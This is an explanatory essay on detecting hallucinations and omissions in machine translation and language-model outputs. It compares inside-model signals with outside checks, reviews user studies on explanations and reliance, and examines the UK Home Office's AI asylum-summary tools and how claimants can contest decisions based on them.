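LaBSE can compare two sentences only if it has learned both languages well. The patients who received the worst discharge instructions spoke languages such as Somali and Armenian, which have less text to learn from. Looking inside the model doesn't require a second model that has learned the language well.

HalOmi compared inside and outside checks on 18 translation directions, using a public translation model that covers 200 languages. Professional translators marked the hallucinations and omissions. Both kinds of check worked well for well-resourced languages such as Spanish and Chinese. For Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, most outside checks did much worse, and XNLI did little better than guessing. The best detector of any kind had an average score of 0.79 on these languages, compared with 0.89 on the well-resourced ones.

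One outside check, BLASER-QE, had been trained on a very wide range of languages, and it beat the inside methods at finding hallucinations in the low-resource languages. The inside methods therefore had an advantage only over outside checks that did not cover those languages. Source contribution and LaBSE had both beaten the model's own probability on fully detached German output, but across all the translation directions the probability was a steadier sign of hallucination than either. *HalOmi* is also small, with only 145 to 197 examples for each language pair according to *OTTAWA* (2024).

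Looking inside the model did best at finding omissions. Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation to measure how much each source word had influenced the translation. In one example, the Spanish translation kept the English statement that the discovery of a tomb in 1922 had made its owner a celebrity, but omitted the statement that the tomb, unlike many others, had escaped robbery. The reversed score was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for a sentence that the system had translated in full. Such a check is especially useful because readers cannot see what is missing, but detection was generally less accurate for omissions than for hallucinations.

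People can also build an outside check for a neglected language, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) did for Sinhala-to-English translation in *Fact over Fiction*. They altered correct English translations by changing names and numbers, or by swapping subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" became "The client contacted the manager". A network trained on these examples scored 0.97 on new ones. When the researchers removed the Sinhala text, its score fell to the level of guessing, so the network was comparing the translation with the original rather than just spotting clumsy edits.

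However, both the training and the test used artificial errors, and Dale and colleagues found that results on provoked hallucinations are a poor guide to results on natural ones. The method's accuracy on natural errors in Sinhala translation is therefore uncertain. Its practical advantage is that it works on any translation system's output, and Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran it on eight systems.

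### Whether the signals survive in general language models

A dedicated translation model receives one sentence and translates it. A general language model may also receive instructions, a glossary, earlier messages or a few sample translations. Because it can make good use of these, a low contribution from the source sentence is less suspicious.

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) tested the measure on models with 7 billion parameters that received several sample translations before each new sentence. For Tower, a model specialised for translation, low source contribution identified fully detached output well, with scores of 0.97 from German to English and 0.89 from English to Russian. For the general model Llama 2, the score from English to Russian was 0.52, close to chance.

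Tower's hallucinations were mostly exact copies of one of the sample translations. In one hallucination, the sentence to be translated contributed only about a quarter as much as the first sample did. This measure helps explain the error by showing which part of the input influenced the output most. But a few lines of ordinary code could detect the copies by comparing the output with the samples, without looking inside the model.

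For question answering, researchers usually train a small detector on a model's internal numbers, using answers labelled right or wrong. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether such a detector still works in another language. For six open models that can handle Arabic, they recorded the output token probabilities and how the internal vectors and attention weights changed from layer to layer. They used GPT-4o to label the answers. The table gives scores on Arabic questions for detectors trained on Arabic answers and for detectors trained on English answers to the same set of questions.

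| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Alansari and colleagues write that performance always fell when the language changed, but their figures show no loss for Phi-4-mini in this direction. For ALLaM and SILMA, which their developers had tuned for Arabic, the English detector was no better than guessing. A company that tested its detector only in English could not predict which case applied to its own model.

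Even without a change of language, the best score in the study was 0.86, for Aya on Arabic questions. At that score, the detector would rank a right answer as more suspicious than a wrong one about one time in seven. The main results show that the signals exist and sometimes transfer, but they include no outside check for comparison, so they don't show that the signals catch errors an outside check would miss. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026.

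### Features for names the model can recall facts about

Some researchers have not only detected wrong answers but also found part of the mechanism that produces them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection. Many features are active only for a recognisable topic or situation, which makes them easier to study than the numbers in the original vectors.

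*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that show whether a model can recall facts about a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Some features become active for names the model can recall facts about, and others for names it can't.

The researchers then changed the features while the model was running. Strengthening one kind made a chat model decline questions about people when it could normally answer them, and strengthening the other kind made it invent facts about unknown people when it would otherwise have declined. These effects are much better evidence than a correlation that the model uses the features, because a network can contain information that its output does not use, as the tense experiment described at the start showed.

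The study also suggests that the features for unknown names work by disrupting certain attention heads, which normally carry facts about a name forward to where the answer begins. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the model before its developers turned it into a chatbot. The features they found still controlled whether the chatbot declined to answer, so the later training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

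This partly explains why a model sometimes invents an answer and sometimes declines. It is less useful for judging a particular answer, because a model might recognise a well-known researcher's name, recall a good deal about them and still have to guess their birthday. A check for familiarity would also miss the old passport fee, since the €80 price appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

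### Asking the same question ten times

An outside check on answers can be as simple as repeating the question, which exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, turns this into a measurement. The software collects several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then

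semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Applied to ten answers, the formula gives these values:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten give €80 | 0 |
| Six give €95 and four give €80 | 0.67 |
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 |

The applicant with the new passport leaflet would see roughly the middle row, given the invented probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. A single answer of €80 would look certain, but ten answers would show the conflict.

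Repeating the question does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Without the leaflet, the model in that example gives the old fee with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all ten answers are €80 is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In that case the semantic entropy is zero, although every answer is out of date.

Looking inside the model might catch some of these cases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small Qwen model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question while its internal vector lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example shows only that such cases exist.

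Liang and colleagues give a general reason to expect that looking inside a model can catch some errors that outside checks miss. A model computes its token probabilities from its internal vectors, and the meanings of its answers depend on those probabilities. Each step can lose information, so the vectors contain at least as much information about the model's uncertainty as the answers do. Extracting it usually requires a detector trained on labelled answers, whereas semantic entropy requires only asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the replies.

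Their argument also applies only to information that the model has, whereas an outside check can use information that the model lacks. If the passport fee rose after training ended, a checker could find the new fee on the passport office's website but not in the model's vectors. LaBSE had a similar advantage over source contribution, because it had learned German and English from different data than the translator had.

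### From finding a cause to removing it

Detectors do little to explain why an error occurred. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, tried to explain errors by following a model's internal vector from layer to layer. At each layer, they calculated which words would be most probable if that layer were the last. They then replaced words in the prompt and recorded which of those probable words became less likely. In one example, the word "river" in the prompt made clear which kind of bank was meant. The most probable words were related to rivers at first and to finance in later layers, and a small Qwen model gave the financial answer.

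That is close to the explanation a reader of "The bank is new" would want, but it is less clear how far to trust it. Bhatia and colleagues report an average faithfulness score of 0.71 for their explanations, compared with 0.59 for the best older method. But a language model assigned these scores using only the prompt, the answer, the correct label and the explanation, with no information from inside the model under study. It could judge whether an explanation was plausible but could not directly check whether it was faithful. The four models studied had at most about 1 billion parameters each.

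Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, came closest to using an explanation to make a repair. They studied why a general model sometimes fails to translate at all when told to translate a sentence into Chinese. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of translation requests, then kept the 45 that pushed the model's internal vector in a consistent direction. Switching off such features in one late layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points, while doubling their activity lowered it. Strengthening a single feature cut the rate for Chinese from 19.2% to 10.4% and also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

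Changing features while the model runs takes too much computing for everyday use, so the team sought a lasting fix by training the model further on 20,000 good translations of sentences for which the features had stayed weakest. The table compares this selection with other ways of choosing the same number of examples.

| Further training on | Hallucination rate, English to Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | 19.15% |
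| Random examples | 3.62% |
| The best translations | 2.12% |
| Good translations where the features were weak | 0.90% |

Knowledge of the internals helped, but most of the improvement came simply from training on translations, which doesn't require finding any features. When Wu and colleagues used the Gemma features to choose examples for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the hallucination rate was 0.30%, slightly worse than the 0.20% from random examples. They also counted empty output and text in the wrong language as hallucinations. Readers would usually notice those errors, and the repair may do less for fluent inventions like the shopping site Tmall.

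Researchers in the field take a similarly measured view of interpretability. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 138 people who work on language technology. Nearly all considered interpretability and analysis research important, but most thought the previous five years of progress would have been slower without it, but still possible. Respondents who worked in the area rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Even supporters complained that it gave people too little to act on.

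### Who can look inside

Most people who use a commercial translator or chatbot receive only text, so they cannot compute source contribution or see whether a feature for unknown names was active. They can ask a question several times and compare the answers, or run the original and the translation through a separate checking program. Outside researchers cannot test inside checks on these systems either, so Dale and colleagues insisted on a publicly available model for their benchmark.

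Providers do have access, so they could run inside checks and show users a warning. Users would have to trust the provider's account of how often the warnings are right, unless an independent tester could measure it. The computation required is another obstacle. The method for calculating source contribution was so demanding that *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* covered only fairly small models.

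A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can use both kinds of check. Whenever it changed models, it would have to retest the inside check, and perhaps rebuild it, because the patterns found in one network may not exist in the next. A program that compares the English letter with the Somali one would still run, but the hospital would need to confirm that it catches the new model's errors too.

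## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on an output?

A warning or explanation protects people only if it changes what they do. If a translation tool adds a reassuring note to every output, a doctor will hand out wrong translations along with the right ones.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. An explanation can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. In this invented example, a doctor judges 20 translations, first without explanations and then with them.

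| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good translations accepted | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Bad translations accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 |

The explanations led the doctor to accept two more good translations and two more bad ones, so the doctor makes as many mistakes as before, although now with more confidence.

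### Four aids for a translation the user cannot read

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four aids on 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. They judged each translation once on its own and again with one of these aids:

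- highlights on suspect words in the Spanish, from a quality estimation system
- a written explanation of fewer than three sentences, in which the language model Llama 3 assessed the translation
- a backtranslation, in which Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English
- a table of questions about the English text, with one answer taken from the original and another from the backtranslation, coloured to show whether they matched

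The researchers excluded one person who failed the attention checks, which left 18 people and 360 decisions for each aid.

| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 |

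Three of the four aids produced significant gains, but the gain from error highlights was small enough to be due to chance. The highlights marked words that the participants could not read, and one participant complained that the tool never showed what those words meant.

The last two columns show that the written explanation led people to correct as many mistakes as the backtranslation did, but also to abandon nearly twice as many right decisions. With a backtranslation or a question table, people compared two English texts and drew their own conclusion. Users rated all three aids as equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, so their ratings did not reflect this difference.

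After seeing their aid, the question-table group made significantly more correct decisions than the groups with highlights or written explanations, but did not differ significantly from the backtranslation group. The question-table group had also done best before seeing the aid, so part of its lead probably came from the people in it. No group judged the translations twice without an aid, so part of every gain may come from taking a second look.

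The researchers had planted errors in existing translations and chosen 10 that were safe to share and 10 that were not, but bad translations are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 50 translations in 1,000 are bad and people judge them as well as the question-table group did, catching 68.7% of the bad ones and accepting 84.8% of the good ones. They would stop about 34 bad translations and let 16 through. They would also hold back about 144 good ones, so about four in five of the translations they held back would be fine. Without any aid, they would stop only 25 bad translations and hold back about 254 good ones. The aid would still be worth having, but people might well check less carefully if they rarely met an error.

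### When a backtranslation reassures for no good reason

A backtranslation can make a correct translation look wrong. For example, "The bench is new" may be correctly translated as "Die Bank ist neu" but come back as "The bank is new". A backtranslation can also make a bad translation look right, because the system may undo its own mistake when it translates back into English. This is less likely with planted errors, since Google Translate did not make them.

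In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write queries for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. A system translated the queries into Czech or Estonian, and the writers could reword their English until they were satisfied. Sometimes they saw a backtranslation, highlights on doubtful words, suggested paraphrases or some combination of these. Native speakers later scored the results.

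Backtranslation raised writers' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but translation quality did not change significantly. Across the experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14. Writers trusted a fast Czech system as much as a slower one that translated better.

This result is compatible with the gains that Ki and colleagues found. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final text, which had little room to improve because it already averaged 4.2 out of 5. They did not ask anyone to accept or reject a translation. Someone may also recognise a bad translation from its backtranslation without knowing how to reword the original. Rewording did sometimes work. The system translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and adding "language" fixed the error.

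### Doctors who cannot read Chinese

An aid that improves decisions on average may not be the one that catches the most dangerous errors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google's Chinese translation of sentences from real discharge instructions. Bilingual doctors had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate. The participants decided first without help, then with either a backtranslation or a quality estimation label such as "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source".

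The main score combined accuracy with confidence, rated from 1 to 5. A right decision earned 0.2 points per level of confidence and a wrong one lost the same amount, so a doctor who was wrong with full confidence lost a whole point. With quality labels, the average score rose from 11.2% to 19.6% of the maximum. With backtranslations, it rose only from 7.9% to 8.6%.

For dangerous errors, however, doctors with a backtranslation did better than those with a quality label. When instructions for taking two antibiotics were translated inadequately, 94% of doctors with a backtranslation withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a quality label. For an instruction about epilepsy drugs, whose translation the bilingual doctors rated life-threatening, the figures were 97% and 80%. The quality estimation system had given its best label to two of the nine translations that posed a moderate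 or greater risk.

The labels were more useful than backtranslation for helping doctors accept good translations, but less useful for helping them stop bad ones. A hospital that fears one wrong antibiotic dose more than several unnecessary calls to an interpreter should prefer backtranslation, or use both. The doctors had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5) than in backtranslation (1.6).

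Experiencing errors may also make people more careful. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who did not know both languages relied too much on imperfect translations, but that seeing the consequences of errors during the study was enough to make them reconsider.

### Arguments and evidence for an answer

A question-answering system can offer an argument for its answer or show evidence. These have had different effects.

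*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three tasks, with 1,626 participants in all. In one task, people answered logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. The model was right on 65% of the questions and people working alone on about 67%. People did better when they saw the model's answer and its confidence, but adding a written argument for the answer brought no significant further gain. The arguments for correct answers came from an exam guide, and the researchers wrote equally polished ones for the wrong answers. The arguments improved people's decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The other two tasks involved judging whether reviews were positive, and highlighting the influential words in a review did not improve on showing the model's confidence.

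Evidence helped more in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), where the explanations were Wikipedia passages shown with the system's confidence. Participants accepted or rejected the system's answers to 40 factual questions, half of which it had got wrong. They earned 15 cents for each correct answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one they accepted.

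| What people received | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Spoken answer only | 57.2% |
| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% |
| The same, with a spoken evidence sentence | 75.6% |
| The same, with a spoken paragraph | 70.4% |
| Answer, confidence and paragraph on screen | 77.6% |

A paragraph of explanation helped people who could reread it but was too long for people who only heard it. González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped because it gave people new information, whereas highlights in a review mark words the reader already has. A logical argument about an exam question adds no new facts either.

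People accepted 30% of the wrong answers even with a paragraph of evidence on screen. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but the passage it showed identified him only as a Portuguese friar. Passages like this one, which sounded relevant and misled people, accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors. The researchers had removed questions where the answer was right but the passage did not justify it, so evidence may be less helpful in ordinary use.

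### Explanations and sources from a language model

Current chatbots usually explain their answers even when nobody asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of these explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 people eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The model's answer was right half the time, and appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

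| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the model was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| People's accuracy when the model was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when the model was wrong, from 1 to 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

When the model was wrong, an explanation made people more confident and less accurate. Sources also raised their confidence, but made them more accurate.

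Averaging the two accuracy rows gives 44.5% for the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. The explanation improved the average mainly by getting people to agree with the model more often, which helps when the model is usually right. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would score 72% with an explanation and 69% with sources. The case for sources is therefore strongest where a few wrong answers could do serious harm.

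Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The study's links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas audits suggest that links in deployed products are less reliable.

Inconsistencies in an explanation could help people spot a wrong answer. The model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations in the study had this flaw, and better-written explanations would remove the clue without correcting the answers.

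Showing more of a model's reasoning has not solved the problem. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) gave participants a relevant fact and told them the AI did not have it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% for a brief version and 81.7% for a long one) than when they did not (77.3%).

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. People judged 53.8% of the answers correctly with no explanation. They judged 60.4% correctly when shown the model's full reasoning, and the same share when shown a list of arguments for and against its answer. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people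 tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only modestly. People accepted about 47% of the wrong answers with two-sided arguments and about 55% with the full reasoning, but with 25 people in each group this difference could be chance.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they related to the verdict. People accepted no more wrong advice with these explanations than with none, although the researchers warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive.

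### Links from a summary to its source

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) ran a comparable experiment on summaries in *Traceable Text*. Twenty people read medical records beside AI summaries. In half of the tasks, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the record. The researchers tested whether readers could answer questions about the records, but did not ask them to accept or reject the summaries.

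When the summary contained a hallucination relevant to the question, readers answered correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them, although they had the full record in both cases. They also took less time with the links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Their confidence did not change significantly. When experts had verified the summary, accuracy rose from 75% without the links to 90% with them, but this difference could have been due to chance. The questions were designed to be tricky and the records were only about 300 words long, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

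Readers could also press a key to highlight every passage the summary had used, leaving the omitted passages unmarked. The experiment did not test whether this helped people find omissions.

*CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags possible omissions and hallucinations in medical summaries. In a small trial, the share of real omissions identified during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. The higher figure counts every real omission the tool flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study.

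### Do the useful aids explain the model?

Most of the aids that worked do not show how the model produced its output. A backtranslation shows what the Spanish probably means, and a link shows where to check a phrase. Mehandru and colleagues say their aids give feedback people can act on but do not explain how the translator works internally.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the answers came from ChatGPT and the links from another product, Perplexity, so the sources had played no part in producing the answers. The links were entirely unfaithful as citations, but they helped people because the pages were accurate. Kambhamettu and colleagues likewise had a language model match phrases to passages after it had written the summary. By contrast, the system that González and colleagues tested copied its answers from the passages it displayed, so the page about Saint Anthony was the actual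 source of that answer. Knowing this did not protect people who failed to notice that the page never mentioned adoption.

A way to check an output has therefore helped people decide whether to accept it more reliably than an account of how the model reached it. This weakens the case for interpretability as an aid to everyday users, but a faithful account of a model's reasoning could still be useful, since none of the experiments tested one. People wrote the law-school arguments, and the researchers chose their method for highlighting reviews partly because human judges preferred its results, which shows that the highlights seemed plausible but not that they reflected the model's reasoning.

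Users may already mistake these aids for faithful explanations. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses explained, at least somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers.

Information from inside a model can help people even when it doesn't explain the output. In the study by González and colleagues, hearing the system's confidence score raised the share of correct decisions from 57.2% to 68.1%. The researchers had first adjusted the scores to match more closely how often the system was right. Interpretability research could supply better warnings of this kind, and a doctor could act on one without understanding source contribution.

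The translation aids tested here also help the person who sends the text. Ki and colleagues point out that a backtranslation would not suit their participants' Spanish-speaking neighbour, because the neighbour cannot read English. A patient at home with a Chinese discharge letter is in the same position and depends on the doctor having checked it.

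## Can people challenge a decision that rests on an opaque translation, summary or answer?

A patient who gets a confusing letter can ask the doctor about it. Someone whose asylum claim the state has refused needs a formal way to dispute the decision and have it changed. Lawyers and policymakers call this contestability. To contest a decision that rests on a system's output, a person has to:

1. know that officials used the system
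2. see what it produced
3. compare the output with the evidence
4. get someone with authority to reconsider

Suppose a woman tells an asylum interviewer that police arrested her twice for protesting. An AI summary of the interview mentions only one arrest, and an official refuses her claim partly because one arrest does not suggest that the police are still interested in her. If she saw the summary, she could point out the mistake at once without knowing how the model works.

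### Two tools in the British asylum system

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum have a well-founded fear of persecution. Its officials rely on what the claimant says in an interview and on information about the country the claimant has fled. They have an AI tool for each of these sources. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, and Asylum Policy Search answers officials' questions from the department's notes on other countries. Both tools run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

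The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which officials with and without each tool logged their cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
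| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

A summary saved officials 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of their review time, so a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Specialists read every summary before officials received it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later checked a sample of the decisions and found that a similar share were sound with and without the tool. But because the worst summaries never reached officials, the pilot could not show how they would affect decisions. The Home Office did not give the size of the sample, and its scoring of decisions was unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that senior caseworkers checked the work of the specialists who assess quality. In the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, only 28% of these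 checks on decisions had a satisfactory result.

The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said that this reduced the time they saved. This finding is more useful than the one critics often repeat, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey that the Home Office analysed, so 23% probably means six officials.

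### The checks after the rollout

Policy Search reached every decision-making unit by July 2025, and the summaries followed on 27 April 2026. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, what is known about their quality since then comes from a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, published on WhatDoTheyKnow. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The other 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail, or that someone flags, go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 sent there failed that review. If the second review is final, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%.

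Open Rights Group concludes that errors are more common than in the pilot, but the two sets of checks used different standards. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary just because information was missing. Since the rollout, a summary has failed only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A summary that accurately described one arrest and omitted the other could therefore pass, unless the specialist thought the omission made it useless. The share of summaries with a serious omission could be higher than 22%.

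Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this percentage is based on the group's estimate of about 70,000 cases between April and July. The sample is large enough to measure the failure rate. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%, however many summaries there were. But the checks give an individual claimant almost no protection, because for nearly every other summary, only the official handling the case might notice an error. Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate is anywhere near 15%, officials must be overlooking most bad summaries or not reporting them.

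Less is known about Policy Search. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, calls its effectiveness and reliability "varied", and the Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Home Office has stopped testing it. Tuckett also found that some officials had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters.

### What claimants can find out

Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them that it exists. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible states that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this (Norris, 2026). His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants are "not specifically told" about it.

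Outsiders know little more, because the Home Office has refused to publish the prompt (the model's instructions for summarising) and has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts and prosecution services have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office told Illingworth's sources that it is completing its records "retrospectively". In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld the department's refusal to release material about how it evaluated the pilots.

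The woman in the example would learn of the mistake only if her refusal letter mentioned a single arrest. She could then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that can read the transcript itself and restore the missing arrest without anyone explaining why the model left it out. This is a real safeguard, but appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average when the Electronic Immigration Network reported on the pilots in April 2025. A successful appeal may not improve the tool. Tuckett found that after the Home Office changed its casework software, it could no longer tell decision-making units the appeal outcomes of their decisions. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

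### Officials decide, and the tool assists

Ministers reply that the tools do not make decisions. In another answer, Norris explains that officials cannot use a summary to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Officials who do so can find the second arrest in that evidence.

In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that a human signature does not solve the problem, because the tool writes what the official reads before deciding. They add that officials do not have to check a summary against the transcript. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that the tool can save 23 minutes only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Still, officials with a summary spent a third less time on the transcript,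 and nobody has shown that they read it as carefully.

Decision-makers' working conditions make careful reading harder. In the inspector's survey of 252 of them, 84% said senior managers put the quantity of their work first, and only 2% said quality. They typically leave the job after about 11 months. The Home Office's check on whether officials considered all the evidence does not cover the accuracy of the summary.

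None of the 11 officials interviewed after the summary pilot thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence. In the 2026 experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, AI summaries with a planted error about a road sign led many people to misremember a film they had watched a day or two earlier. The Home Office could measure the influence directly by giving officials practice cases, some with an important fact missing from the summary, and comparing their decisions.

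Withdrawing the tool would not make the decisions reliable. In the year to October 2025, before the summaries came into general use, reviewers rated only 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory and gave 6% the lowest score, which includes decisions that are probably wrong. A good summary might help a tired official notice an arrest mentioned on page 43. The objection to the present arrangement is that claimants cannot correct a summary that is bad.

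### The legal opinion of March 2026

Open Rights Group commissioned three barristers to assess the tools. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, they advise that fairness entitles claimants to know that officials are using AI on their claim, to know how they are using it, and to receive the summary. They say that failing to tell claimants about the use of AI is "likely to be unlawful".

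The barristers base this on existing law, since Britain has no general statute on AI. An official who relies on a summary that omits a material fact may have failed to consider relevant evidence, which is a ground for challenging the decision in court. A department must also make adequate enquiries before it acts, so the barristers think the Home Office has to measure the tools' accuracy and check whether they affect some groups more than others. Under data protection law, an inaccurate summary of someone's interview is inaccurate personal data, which the person should be able to have corrected.

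The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group, not a ruling, and the barristers wrote it before the summaries went into general use. But its argument about disclosure does not depend on the error rate, and ministers have since confirmed that claimants are not told. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* describes the opinion as opening the way to legal challenges. The inspectorate may also investigate. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the inspectorate had asked the group for information while choosing its topics for 2027. The Home Office responded that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

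### A witness letter translated with ChatGPT

Claimants and their witnesses use AI too. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes an appeal that the First-tier Tribunal decided in October 2026. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that he knew the appellant from political activity in Egypt and that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. YR first told the judge that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", the kind of sentence a chatbot adds for its user.

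When questioned again, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it, and that his daughter had compared the two versions. The judge regretted that the appellant's solicitors had not spotted the sentence before filing the letter. The Home Office's representative argued only that YR claimed more about the appellant's political role than the appellant did, not that the translation made the evidence less reliable. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how much weight a machine translation deserves.

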